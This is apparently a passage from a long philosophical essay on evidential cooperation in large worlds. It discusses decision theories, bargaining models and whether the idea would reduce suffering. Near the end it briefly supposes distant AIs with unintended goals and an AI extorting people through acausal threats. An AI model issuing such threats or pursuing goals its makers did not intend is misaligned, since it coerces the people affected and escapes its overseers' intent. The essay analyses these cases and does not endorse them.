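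This instability weakens correlations with everyone, so it damages ECL less than it may seem to. If a person's mood also makes her decisions poor evidence about people who share her values, *s* falls along with *o*, and their ratio may not change. The case against ECL therefore depends mainly on the link between origins and values.

Even if some agents with different values make decisions correlated with yours, the link between values and ways of thinking suggests that they came to think like you by some unusual route. You therefore can't assume that their values are typical of the universe as a whole. You might make sacrifices for values that are common among distant agents in general but rare among the ones whose decisions correlate with yours.

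DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also doubts that ECL gives humans or early AI systems a reason to act differently, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents should plausibly expect much stronger correlations with those who share their values than with those who do not. In the condition above, *o*/*s* would then be small, and helping others would be worthwhile only when they gain far more than the agent gives up.

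### Replies to the shared-values objection

Oesterheld anticipated a version of this objection, in which a person's decisions correlate only with those of near-copies, who want the same things anyway. He answered that rationality and values can vary independently. A decision theory such as EDT specifies how to choose given one's beliefs and goals, but not the goals themselves. So agents with all kinds of values could use it, along with all kinds of methods for working out how probable one thing is given another.

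This establishes that an agent could share your decision theory without sharing your values, but not that such agents are common, or that your decision is as much evidence about them as about people like you. Showing that requires the earlier point about reasons. The argument for ECL doesn't rely on any particular values, and its conclusion is that you should help agents with other goals, whatever your own are. If a suffering-focused person accepts the argument on its merits, her acceptance seems to be evidence about anyone who weighs the same merits, including people who mainly want to create happiness.

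Lukas Finnveden discusses this case in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, comparing people with downside-focused values, who prioritize preventing bad outcomes, with people with upside-focused values, who prioritize securing good ones. If someone in the second group did something to benefit the first, her choice could be evidence that distant people with her values also help the other side, and that distant people on the other side help hers. The two sides consider almost the same arguments, which suggests that her choice is similarly strong evidence for both conclusions. People from both groups on Earth have thought about ECL in similar ways, so in this case nobody has to speculate about whether people with different values would find the argument worth considering.

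A decision might be especially good evidence about agents who react to such arguments much as you do, and sharing your values might be an important part of that resemblance. Your choice is the strongest evidence about people in exactly your position, but they are few compared with the agents who resemble you loosely. Finnveden worries that even this broader group might mostly share your values.

He remains very uncertain but thinks that his actions are only somewhat weaker evidence about people who don't share his values than about people who do. Averaging over his uncertainty, he estimates that the evidence is at least 10 percent as strong. He concludes that he should care at least 10 percent as much about the other people's values as about his own. If the two groups are equally large, he should then help the others whenever this does more than 10 times as much good by their values as he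 gives up by his own. The ratio in Oesterheld's introductory example is 100 to 1, well above this threshold.

Finnveden calls all this speculation and doesn't derive the 10 percent from a model, but averaging over uncertainty makes it hard to get a much lower number. Suppose you are 90 percent confident that your decision tells you nothing about agents with other values, and you give the remaining 10 percent to the view that it tells you as much about them as about agents who share your values. If *s* is the same in both cases, the expected value of *o* is a tenth of *s*, which matches Finnveden's figure. To get down to 1 percent, you would have to be 99 percent confident in the pessimistic view, and the arguments about shared origins hardly justify that.

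But someone who reaches 10 percent in this way should think there is a 90 percent chance that she gains nothing from cooperating, and that people who share her values also make sacrifices and get nothing back. Oesterheld's comparison with the balls leaves out this kind of shared uncertainty, although 10 percent is far higher than the chance that a Pascal's mugger will keep his promise.

The estimate is about humans with different values. Finnveden expects weaker correlations with aliens and would be surprised if ECL gave the values of random aliens more than half the weight of one's own. He is less sure that our decisions are any evidence about the choices of distant AIs whose goals differ from what their creators intended, since the minds of those AIs and the decisions they face probably differ more from ours. Applying an estimate for one kind of agent to another requires a separate argument.

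### Whether the correlations are matters of fact

The strength of a correlation depends partly on what a person already knows, although the arguments so far treat it as something a person could simply be right or wrong about. Oesterheld notes that talk of correlated decisions only makes sense if probabilities describe an agent's state of belief. If two identical programs are run a thousand times and cooperate every time, a statistician will find no correlation in the record, because neither decision ever varies. The correlation exists only for someone who doesn't yet know what the programs will do.

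A person deciding whether to cooperate has to judge what distant agents would probably do if she cooperated and what they would probably do if she defected. In practice, she will not find out what they did. Even if she could, this would test only her judgement about the choice she made.

Two reasoners who disagree about tomorrow's weather or an unproved theorem can expect their views to converge as they get more evidence. But they could keep getting better at predicting such facts and still disagree about what would follow from decisions that nobody makes.

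This could prevent cooperation between agents who both want it. Suppose Alice is considering a commitment that she hopes Bob will match. Her experience with other agents suggests that he would defect, so she doesn't make it. Bob, who judges such things in his own way, correctly expected that he would match it. Because Alice never makes the commitment, she never discovers her mistake, and they could repeat this failure indefinitely.

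There is some reason to hope that very capable reasoners would avoid this. Some ways of thinking about what other agents would do may work so much better than the rest that every intelligent agent eventually adopts them. An agent could also experiment by occasionally cooperating when it expects a bad response, though this doesn't help if it never sees the response. Humans in contact with each other manage fairly well because they have similar brains and have learned to communicate. None of this supports a precise estimate of the correlation between people on Earth and agents in unreachable regions.

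FDT does not avoid the problem, because it relies on the suppositions about impossible outputs that Schwarz objected to. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that working out what would follow from such suppositions is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, the LessWrong user jessicata (2026) argues that this problem has no solution because it is not well posed. She claims that there is no fact about what would be true if a program returned an answer it does not return, so nobody can adequately formalize FDT.

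If that is right, it undermines the FDT argument for cooperating with distant agents, at least in the form Yudkowsky and Soares gave it. It does not refute ECL in general. A follower of EDT can be uncertain which output her procedure will give and can assign probabilities to other agents' choices conditional on each output. She doesn't need a fact about what an impossible output would lead to. But she still needs a way to choose those probabilities, and other reasonable agents may choose different ones.

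### If evidential decision theory is wrong

Under CDT, you have no reason to cooperate with agents you cannot affect, however strongly their decisions correlate with yours. Your choice does not change whether a distant civilisation helps your values. Someone who follows CDT can agree that her cooperating would be very good news about what distant agents do, and still not count this as a reason to cooperate.

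Many philosophers hold this position. Oesterheld mentions a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which about 30 percent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. Oesterheld, however, finds the arguments against CDT much more convincing than those for it. He also points out that superrationality works under most alternatives to CDT, so someone who rejects EDT, for example because it recommends paying in XOR blackmail, can still accept ECL.

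Followers of CDT sometimes have a reason to become more cooperative. Suppose a powerful being announces that it will copy you tonight and that tomorrow you will play the donation game against 19 copies. If you can bind yourself to cooperate before the copying, your decision will cause all the copies to cooperate, so under CDT you should do it. But ECL is mainly about agents that already exist or developed independently of you, and nothing you decide today has any causal effect on them. Oesterheld notes that a weaker version of the argument survives if the many-worlds interpretation is true, since your present self causally influences its successors in many future branches. Those successors will mostly share your values, however, which leaves less to trade.

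The Evidentialist's Wager is an argument that even people who think CDT is probably correct should often follow EDT. It begins with a medical version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only box B, and none if she expected you to take both.

Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking box B alone. Under EDT, if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking only box B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. If you are unsure which theory is correct, you can weight each difference by your confidence in that theory. If your confidence is *e* in EDT and 1 − *e* in CDT, taking only box B is better when *e* × 8.8 is greater than 1 − *e*, so *e* must be above about 10 percent.

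If a large universe contains a million distant people facing the same problem, and your choice is equally good evidence about what each of them will choose, the difference between your options is about 8.8 million lives under EDT. It is still one life under CDT, because you cannot affect what happens to the distant patients. You should then take only box B even if your confidence in EDT is as low as one in 8 million. The wager is aimed at altruists, because it requires caring about distant patients as much as nearby ones.

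One reply is that the stakes can't be compared across decision theories, but this is not very convincing here, because CDT and EDT place the same value on a life saved and disagree about which probabilities to use when evaluating an act. A better reply is to question the rule for handling uncertainty between the theories. Someone might think she should follow the theory she finds most likely to be correct. She might also ask whether the rule that weighs the two theories is itself causal or evidential, which would raise the same dispute one level up.

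The wager also looks a lot like Pascal's mugging when one's confidence in EDT is tiny. Oesterheld's reply about independent chances does not apply, because if EDT is wrong, none of the distant lives is a reason to leave box A behind. To follow the wager, a person who is 99.9999 percent sure of CDT would have to let a patient die for a theory she almost entirely rejects. The wager is more reasonable for someone whose confidence in EDT is 20 or 30 percent, and given how divided philosophers are, it is hard to justify a much lower confidence than that.

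Another difficulty is that if an infinite universe contains infinitely many lives saved and infinitely many lost whatever you do, the totals do not favour either act. Defenders of the wager answer that anyone who wants to compare infinite worlds will probably need a view that supports the wager. Negatively correlated agents might also cancel out the benefits, but only if they were about as numerous as positively correlated ones.

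However, the wager does not help with the shared-values objection, because it increases the weight of whatever EDT recommends. In the medical case, EDT recommends taking only box B even if every correlated agent shares your values, since all of you want to save lives. But ECL requires giving up something you value for something others value. If your decision is evidence mostly about agents who share your values, EDT recommends against this, and the wager gives an altruist who is unsure about decision theory even more reason to stick to her own priorities.

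## What correlated agents would agree on, and what it means for suffering

Suppose a suffering-focused person's decisions are evidence about the decisions of many distant agents with other values. To cooperate with them, she has to work out which agreement they would all arrive at, because they can't tell her what they want or propose terms. She also has to work out whether that agreement would leave less suffering in the universe.

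### When helping others is worthwhile

Oesterheld introduces ECL with the example of someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where hardly any is left. She can keep reducing suffering, which gains 1 unit for her own values, or she can gain 100 units for distant agents who also care about other things, for example by founding a society whose members live happily, make art and do science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting. Her world still contains wars, loneliness and suffering wild animals, and she could relieve much of this without giving up much art.

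Each can now do more for the other's values than for her own. If they reason alike, the suffering reducer's decision to found the society is evidence that the art lover relieves the suffering.

To find out when such a sacrifice is worthwhile, Oesterheld assumes that *n* agents all make the same choice and that their goals neither conflict nor overlap. Each can produce *b*ᵤ units for her own values, or *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If everyone looks after her own values, each gets *b*ᵤ. If everyone helps others, each of the *n* agents has a *k*/*n* chance of picking any particular one, who can therefore expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ units. Helping others is better when

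*k* · *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ > *b*ᵤ.

If *k* is 1, each agent should give her own values no priority and help a stranger whenever she can do more for the stranger's values than for her own. This drastic conclusion depends on perfect correlation and on everyone being in the same position.

Agents can gain from cooperating even if they can't repay the ones who help them. Oesterheld imagines six players in a circle, each of whom can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2. No player can repay their benefactor, but if all six reason alike, they each end up with $5 by giving and $2 by keeping. A suffering reducer could likewise gain by helping agents who can't prevent suffering, as long as her decision is evidence about what agents who can prevent it will do.

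### A single utility function for everyone

Real agents differ in what they own and what they are good at, so what each should do is less obvious. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who all like cake and reason the same way. They can send each other cake but can't talk. The table shows one exchange that would make all of them better off.

| | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Before | After |
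|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (worth 5) |
| **Player 2** | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry (worth 4) |
| **Player 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (worth 1) | 2 vanilla (worth 2) |

Infinitely many other exchanges would also benefit everyone. A player who knows that the others think as she does can't tell from that alone which one they have in mind.

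Oesterheld's solution is for all the agents to adopt the same goal. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi narrows down what this goal could be. It assumes that the agents and the compromise all follow the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that if every agent likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. The compromise must then be equivalent to a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions,

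*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

where none of the weights λ is negative. This is the compromise utility function. Under ECL, each agent would maximize it with whatever resources she has, wherever she is.

Cooperating agents can all end up worse off if each gives her own values extra weight. For example, if two agents both count their own values double, and each can gain either 10 for herself or 15 for the other, both choose the 10. They would have gained 15 each if they had weighed both sets of values equally. Oesterheld suspected that biased weights always cause some loss of this kind but had no proof. Treutlein has since shown that unless all cooperators maximize the same weighted sum, some other outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. However, agents do have a reason to favour their own values if they expect to correlate mostly with others who share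 them.

The compromise is easier to follow when utility functions add up region by region, as many do. Total suffering in the universe is the sum of the suffering in each part of it, so someone can reduce it here without knowing what others do elsewhere. Someone who cares about average happiness, or who wants at least one proof of a famous theorem to exist somewhere, would need that information.

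A compromise utility function isn't enough to solve that kind of problem. Oesterheld gives the example of 20 players who cannot communicate and may each send a telegram. If exactly five do, those five get a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Everyone agrees that five players should send one, but not on which five. Their best strategy is for each to send a telegram with probability 1/4, which succeeds only about 20 percent of the time.

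### Setting the weights

The weights determine how much of everyone's effort goes into preventing suffering. Giving every utility function a weight of 1 doesn't settle how much each agent counts, because a utility function only represents how an agent compares her options. Multiplying it by 100 doesn't change her preferences, but it makes her count for 100 times as much in the sum.

One could instead rescale every utility function so that the worst possible outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. Oesterheld objects that this neglects agents for whom a great deal is at stake only rarely, such as people who worry about s-risks. If a suffering reducer's scale runs from an astronomical catastrophe to no suffering, an ordinary decision might change her score by a millionth. For an agent who only sorts outcomes into good and bad, the change might be a tenth. A compromise that adds the two scores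 would almost always favor him.

Rescaling also ignores how much each side contributes to the deal. If a millionaire and a beggar with different goals give each other's goals equal weight, the millionaire spends half her fortune on the beggar's goals and gets very little in return, so she would do better not to join.

Oesterheld therefore prefers weights under which everyone expects to gain equally relative to no compromise, perhaps in proportion to the resources they contribute. This still requires comparing gains between agents, but if the comparison is wrong, the gains are only uneven, and nobody loses by taking part. But suitable weights may not exist. In the cake example, the weighted sum is usually highest when one player gets all the strawberry cake and one player gets all the vanilla, which leaves at least one of the three with nothing.

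Agents may also choose different weights if they choose before they know their situation. Oesterheld imagines a machine that will make either strawberry or vanilla cake. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send some cake to himself or 20 percent more to the other. Before they know the flavour, both want all the cake to go to whoever will enjoy it more. Once they learn that it is vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing by keeping to this plan, but an updateless agent would keep to it anyway.

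In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) blog, Lukas Gloor is sceptical about applying this to ECL, which he calls by its older name, multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). Most people already have some idea whether their values would do well or badly under an early commitment. If you commit because you expect to be on the winning side, your decision is poor evidence about what those who expect to lose will decide.

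Views on which no amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering are hard to include in this compromise, because they violate one of the axioms behind the weighted sum. Oesterheld suggests treating agents with such views as if they cared only about the concern they rank highest. That solves the mathematical problem, but the compromise would still accept some extreme suffering if other agents gained enough from it. A suffering reducer could agree to this if she expected it to reduce extreme suffering in the universe overall. Someone who thinks, like Knutsson, that it is especially wrong to expose one person to extreme suffering for another's pure benefit might refuse to take part regardless of the total amount of suffering.

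### When correlations are unequal

Your decision may be better evidence about agents who share your values than about the rest. As before, let *N*ₛ and *N*ₒ be the numbers of distant agents with your values and with other values, and let *s* and *o* be the amounts by which your cooperating raises the probability that an agent in each group cooperates. If each cooperator gives up *a* units of her own values, instead of 1, to provide *b* units for the other side, cooperating is worthwhile when

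*b*/*a* > (*s* · *N*ₛ) / (*o* · *N*ₒ).

Chi and Aldred give an example that meets this condition, using invented numbers. There are a million agents, and 10,000 of them, including you, share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for her own values or split $3 equally among the values of all million agents. Your choice changes the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if she shares your values and by 0.001 if she doesn't.

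If you take the dollar, you can expect about $21 for your values, $20 of it from others who share them. If you divide the $3, you can expect about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values. In the condition, *a* is the roughly $1 that a cooperator gives up, and *b* is the 3 cents that a cooperator from the other group contributes to your values, so *b*/*a* is about 0.03. The right-hand side is 20/990, or about 0.02.

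The result would be the same if all the correlations were somewhat weaker. But if only the correlation with the other group fell, from 0.001 to below about 0.0007, you would do better to take the dollar.

The other side has to benefit too, or its members have no reason to take part. Finnveden considers two kinds of agent in a very large universe, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. The paperclip makers can produce six staples for every paperclip they give up, and the staple makers can produce one paperclip for every staple they give up. If an agent chooses to cooperate, the probability that others of its own kind cooperate is 20 percentage points higher, and the probability that agents of the other kind cooperate is 10 points higher.

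Suppose the two kinds are equally numerous. If every cooperating paperclip maker gives up one paperclip and every cooperating staple maker gives up one staple, the paperclip makers lose out, because they expect to gain 0.1 paperclips and lose 0.2. To benefit, they need the staple makers to give up more than two staples each. The staple makers expect to gain 0.6 staples in return and lose 0.2 for each staple they give up, so they can give up as many as three without losing out. Any number between two and three benefits both sides.

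A quicker test for whether such a deal exists is to multiply four numbers and check whether the product is above 1. Two of them are each side's correlation with the other kind divided by its correlation with its own kind, which is ½ for both sides. The other two are how many units each side can produce for the other per unit it gives up, which are 6 and 1. The product is ½ × ½ × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so a deal exists.

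The number of agents on each side does not appear in this product. If one kind is more common, the terms change, but a deal is still possible. A small minority of suffering-focused agents could therefore take part on fair terms. Finnveden notes that this assumes both sides agree about how common each kind is. They might not, because agents who treat their own existence as evidence that their kind is common will estimate their numbers to be higher than the other side does.

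### Bargaining with agents you know little about

Treutlein's model drops the assumption that everyone knows what everyone else wants. Each agent has a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances. An agent knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to other agents' types. If *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that an agent of type *t* gives to another agent having type *t*′, and *u*(*t*′, *t*) is what an agent of type *t*′ produces for type *t*, then an agent of type *t* can expect

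*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) · Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) · *u*(*t*′, *t*).

The first term is what the agent produces for itself, and the sum covers the other *n* − 1 agents. In a very large universe, the first term hardly matters. A compromise then benefits a type if the gains it expects from other types are greater than what its own members give up, with both weighted by how common it thinks those types are. An agent who is sure that everyone relevant shares its type has nobody to trade with. Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can include doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate.

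The gains can shrink quickly as these probabilities fall. One of Treutlein's examples has two types with equal resources, and the value of resources to each type grows with their square root, so that using four times as much only doubles the value. Let *p* be the probability that each type gives to another agent being of the other type. A symmetrical compromise then works out like this:

| *p* | Share of resources given to the other type | Gain compared with no compromise |
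|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When *p* is low, agents expect less help from the other type and also have less reason to give any, so the gain falls roughly with the square of *p*. It falls more slowly if returns diminish faster, such as when value grows with the logarithm of resources. This is somewhat encouraging for suffering reducers, because even a small concession would be worth a lot if distant agents could prevent most of the suffering under their control with a small part of their resources.

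Treutlein also needs a suitable notion of a stable outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing her choice while the others' choices stay the same, which in this setting means that everyone serves her own values. Treutlein instead adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which players have beliefs about how the others' choices vary with their own. Every choice a player might make has the highest expected value given those beliefs. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can then both cooperate. But the definition also allows far too many other outcomes, since Treutlein proves that any outcome that all players prefer to a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

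To pick one of these outcomes, Treutlein tentatively favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. Suppose one agreement would give two players gains of 10 and 1, while another would give them 4 each. Adding the gains favours the first agreement by 11 to 8, but multiplying them favours the second by 16 to 10. Multiplying one player's utility function by 100 wouldn't change the choice, so nobody has to compare different players' utilities. Unlike methods that rescale the utility functions, the Nash solution also doesn't leave anyone worse off than at the disagreement point.

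Agents who never negotiate have no obvious disagreement point. Without a deal, each agent might pursue her own values, or agents might prepare to harm each other to get better terms.

Some of the agents may also do better by making a separate deal. Finnveden describes a game in which three players, here called Ann, Ben and Cara, start with nothing. Ann and Ben each have a button that gives the other $3 but takes $1 from the presser and $1 from Cara. Cara's button costs her $1 and gives Ann and Ben $1 each. Players can also transfer money.

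If Ann and Ben cooperate without Cara, they gain $2 each and she loses $2. If all three press their buttons, Ann and Ben gain $3 each and Cara loses $3, a total gain of $3. But it would take at least $4 to give Ann and Ben the $2 each they could get on their own and leave Cara no worse off. So however they split the $3, either Ann and Ben prefer to leave her out, or she would rather nobody cooperated.

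Suffering reducers could be in Cara's position. Two groups that want large populations of different kinds might help each other create them and pay little attention to the suffering involved. ECL would then leave the suffering reducers worse off, whether or not they took part.

Treutlein shows that under the Nash bargaining solution, a group of agents can sometimes do better by leaving to make a separate deal. Whether any agreement is stable against such deals depends on how the remaining agents are expected to respond. When each agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities from each region, a stable agreement always exists if the remaining agents are expected to choose, from the policies that use their own resources efficiently, the one that is worst for the group that left. If they are expected to go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no stable agreement.

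### Whether suffering would fall

In a fair compromise, every participant expects to gain by their own values. Suffering reducers who take part should therefore expect less suffering in the universe as a whole, even if some places have more. The suffering reducer who founds a happy society leaves a little suffering unrelieved near her because she expects others to relieve more elsewhere. This expected gain is the most general reason to think ECL would reduce suffering. The size of the reduction depends on how much weight suffering-focused values get and how well other agents understand them.

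Agents with different values may also share a dislike of suffering. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden mentions a view on which a good future has to satisfy many complicated and specifically human values, while a bad future only needs to contain suffering. If that view is right, aliens might share your concern about suffering much more often than your idea of a good future.

He compares the two by multiplying the number of agents who share each concern, adjusted for their power, by their average correlation with you. Suppose 10 times as many agents share your concern about suffering as share your idea of a good future, but they correlate with you only half as strongly on average because they are less like you. Preventing suffering would then become 10 × ½ = 5 times as valuable relative to pursuing your idea of a good future.

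The example applies most directly to people who care about both goals. Someone who cares only about suffering has no second goal to neglect, but she would benefit if many others shifted their efforts this way. Finnveden invented the numbers, and he had thought less about this idea than about the others on his list. The calculation also leaves out how much the other agents care. If they dislike suffering only slightly and care far more about something else, it matters less how many of them there are.

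Chi and Aldred give some support to the idea that concern about suffering is widespread. They expect agents who practise ECL to care about happiness and suffering more often than about matters specific to one planet, such as the traditional family. But they think this is less true of AI systems with goals their makers did not intend, since such systems might value almost anything. If those systems control most of the universe's resources, a dislike of suffering may not be common among the agents with the most influence.

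A compromise could also increase suffering in some places or leave it unchanged. Many people with upside-focused values want large populations, and even a mostly happy population will contain some suffering. Suppose that a new settlement creates 1,000 units of what upside-focused agents want and 20 units of suffering. If the compromise gives their values nine times the weight of suffering-focused values, it will favour the settlement by 9,000 to 20. Suffering reducers still benefit if upside-focused agents prevent more than 20 units of suffering elsewhere for each such settlement. If they prevent less, suffering reducers will have helped to increase total suffering.

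Chi and Aldred quote an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that shows how suffering could persist even when everyone is pleased with a trade. One society puts individual happiness first, and its members tend to be solitary. Another puts meaningful relationships first, and its members often suffer a great deal for love. Both gain if each spends 10 percent of its time on the other's values. But neither gives priority to preventing suffering, and the second may go on accepting most of its own. Someone who wants to reduce suffering should welcome the trade only if the second society's efforts to make its members happier prevent more suffering than the first society's new relationships cause.

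Some agents may want others to suffer, for instance because they believe wrongdoers deserve endless punishment. The weighted sum does not exclude such values. Two agents who want exactly opposite things have nothing to trade, and Oesterheld suggests that if both sides of an issue have roughly equal support, neither should spend resources on it. If opponents of suffering have more total weight, the compromise is to oppose the punishment. But the compromise could allow the punishment if a minority wants it intensely and nearly everyone else is close to indifferent.

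Suffering reducers might want to exclude cruel values from the compromise. Oesterheld warns that leaving some agents out is evidence that others will leave you out. This is less worrying if the rule excludes only values that treat harm as good in itself, because suffering-focused values would pass that test. But if the rule excludes any values one finds repugnant, suffering reducers could be excluded too. People who hope for a universe full of life might find it repugnant to hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering.

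### Values that are hard to benefit

Nobody can calculate the compromise utility function, so people who want to practise ECL need simple rules, which Gloor calls cooperation heuristics in the CLR essay. One he proposes is to benefit other cooperators' values considerably when you would give up little by doing so, and not to harm those values when you would gain little.

Simple rules can fail agents whose values are hard to benefit. If every cooperator chooses a project that nine out of ten value systems support, each project is good by the standards of the compromise, but agents with the tenth set of values have stopped doing their own work and nobody is doing it for them. Gloor therefore objects to simply calling a project good from the perspective of ECL, because that depends partly on whether the person doing it had a much better opportunity to help someone else.

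One remedy is to scale utility functions by how much is usually at stake for each. If good opportunities to benefit some value system are rare, anyone who finds one should then give it special priority. This would help people who mainly want to prevent rare but enormous catastrophes. It isn't clear whether suffering-focused values are hard to benefit in general. In a place with little suffering, there is not much left to prevent, whereas people who want more happy lives can always create another one. But a civilisation about to run vast numbers of simulations might be able to prevent a great deal of suffering by designing them slightly differently.

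People also tend to pick rules that suit them. Gloor calls this superrationalizing, meaning that the rule guiding you differs from the one you think you are following. He illustrates it with two invented groups. Straightforwardists want much the same things as most other agents, so they are happy with a crude rule such as "do what most value systems support" and expect everyone else to use it too. Complicatedists want unusual things and worry about being left out, so they take special care of small minorities. Both groups choose a rule because of their own position, so neither can expect agents in other positions to follow it.

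A suffering reducer who insists that the compromise must above all avoid harm could be making the Complicatedists' mistake. She could also make the opposite mistake if she joins a popular project that does nothing for her values and trusts agents elsewhere to notice when they are well placed to prevent suffering. If she never looks for chances to help people with unusual values herself, she has little reason to think that others do.

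Gloor makes modest practical suggestions. He would include only value systems that people on Earth hold, and weight them by how many of their supporters take ECL seriously and how influential those supporters are. He would then adjust for accidents of history that made some views more common here than one would expect. He suggests that cooperators could occasionally pick a less familiar value system at random and spend an hour thinking about how to benefit it. He also suggests they choose what to work on by comparing their strengths with those of other people on Earth instead of guessing about aliens.

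Leaving out unknown alien values matters less than it might seem, because including more value systems brings in more cooperators but gives each a smaller share of the others' attention.

Gloor also thinks you are less likely to deceive yourself when you work on projects that several value systems already support than when you make trades that require working for something you don't value. Favoring widely supported projects is sensible advice, but it is less helpful to people whose values those projects do little to advance.

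### What a suffering reducer would do differently

The clearest application is to people with downside-focused values and people with upside-focused values. Finnveden recommends that each side help the other a great deal when this requires little sacrifice, and avoid gains that considerably harm the other side. When choosing work, both should give somewhat more weight to what they are good at and less to which values the work serves. For example, a suffering reducer who is an excellent pandemic researcher might work on preventing extinction, if this did not make s-risks much worse. She would expect upside-focused people in similar positions to work on preventing suffering. By Finnveden's 10 percent estimate, this would be worthwhile whenever the gain for upside-focused values was more than 10 times the loss for her own.

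She would also put less effort into winning people over to her side. Finnveden imagines two factions that compete for influence over the future. A supporter of either can spend money on the contest or on something both factions value, such as reducing risks that everyone agrees are terrible. On a distant planet, supporters of the opposite faction face the same choice. If both groups choose the common aim, each faction regains on one planet the influence it loses on the other, and the common aim benefits on both. Oesterheld quotes a similar proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which charities that campaign for and against gun control could redirect some of the money they spend offsetting each other to a cause both support.

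Some moral advocacy is still worthwhile. Oesterheld recommends encouraging people to reflect on their values and take other people's values seriously. A campaign to make people care about a neglected kind of suffering could be part of that, especially if many distant agents would approve of it. But ECL is a reason not to put a lot of resources into taking influence away from other agents who are trying to cooperate.

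Finnveden expects that including aliens in the compromise would only slightly reduce upside-focused people's concern about extinction. Aliens could use the space that humanity left empty, but he gives random alien values at most half the weight of his own, and some of that space might stay empty. A suffering reducer who wants to help upside-focused people should therefore still take their interest in preventing extinction seriously.

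Most of her work would stay the same. She probably knows more about preventing suffering than about the other goals in the compromise, and the compromise needs people who specialize in it. She also has other reasons to do much of what ECL implies she should do. People who help others when it takes little effort and avoid needless conflict tend to get help in return, and anyone unsure about ethics has reason to respect other views.

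*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts ECL in theory, but argues that a person should change her priorities because of it only if some agents whose decisions correlate with hers have different values, and she can find out what those values are, how common they are among these agents, and how to promote them. Knowledge of people on Earth can help her work out how to promote those values, but it is weak evidence of how common each set of values is among correlated agents elsewhere.

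If, like DiGiovanni, she doubts that her decisions are much evidence about what agents with other values do, she can still cooperate with upside-focused people for ordinary reasons. But she should not make sacrifices that only ECL could justify, such as leaving people in agony to found a happy society for the sake of distant strangers.

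## How threats and cooperation affect each other

A suffering reducer who practises ECL considers what agents she can never meet would probably do. An AI that wanted to extort her would rely on this, so she might worry that accepting ECL makes her easier to threaten.

### Whether ECL makes an agent easier to extort

An acausal threat requires the threatener and the target to model each other, and it depends on how the target responds. In ECL, the suffering reducer can help distant agents without knowing any of them individually, and her help doesn't depend on how a particular one behaves.

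Cooperation can be conditional too. On LessWrong, *Acausal trade* describes agents who each predict what the other wants and do it, perhaps without any direct evidence that the other exists. In Oesterheld's account, each cooperates only if the other does, so they need models of each other, such as each other's source code, and some way to avoid an endless loop of predictions. He regards ECL as a special case in which the agents already know that their decisions are correlated and can skip the modelling. This makes ECL much easier to apply, so he recommends it to humans, while most discussion of acausal trade concerns superintelligent AIs. *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, however, treats the two terms as names for the same possibility.

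Knowing more about a counterpart tends to help a threatener, but it weakens the case for ECL because your own choice then gives you less evidence about theirs. Oesterheld cites prisoner's dilemma experiments that hint at this effect in ordinary behaviour. In them, 97 percent of participants defected after learning that the other player had defected, and 84 percent after learning that the other player had cooperated, but only 63 percent defected when they didn't know the other player's choice. Evidential reasoning would explain this pattern, but the usual explanation is that people are irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong evidential intuitions.

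A person with only a vague idea of what distant agents are like can therefore practise ECL and still be a poor target for threats. Her exposure to threats comes mostly from EDT. If she followed EDT but rejected ECL, because she thought her decisions were evidence mainly about people who share her values, she would still have a reason to give in to a distant AI once she was convinced of its threat.

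ECL adds some risk, because practising it well requires learning what distant agents want and how they think. Learning that many of them probably dislike suffering seems fairly harmless, but it could be more dangerous to learn how a specific kind of AI would predict and respond to the person practising ECL.

Commitment races also seem not to arise in ECL, because nobody adapts to anyone else's commitment and so there is no advantage in committing first. If a suffering reducer committed to cooperating only on terms that favour her, she should expect agents who reason as she does to insist on terms that favour them.

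### Whether the difference lasts as agents become more capable

The distinction between relying on similarity and modelling other agents is not entirely sharp. Suppose two agents have always thought alike, but one adopts ECL and the other never considers it. Adopting ECL may then have ended the similarity that was supposed to justify cooperating. To rule this out, an agent has to consider whether her decisions would still correlate with the other agent's once she takes that correlation into account. That may require thinking about how the other agent reasons about agents like her, which is close to what acausal traders do.

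ECL still differs in principle from acausal trade and threats, because it doesn't require the other party to predict anything. If your cooperating were somehow evidence that a distant rock would roll in a direction you liked, EDT would count that in favour of cooperating, even though you could not trade with the rock or threaten it. But the most capable of the agents that matter for ECL may be able to predict one another in detail.

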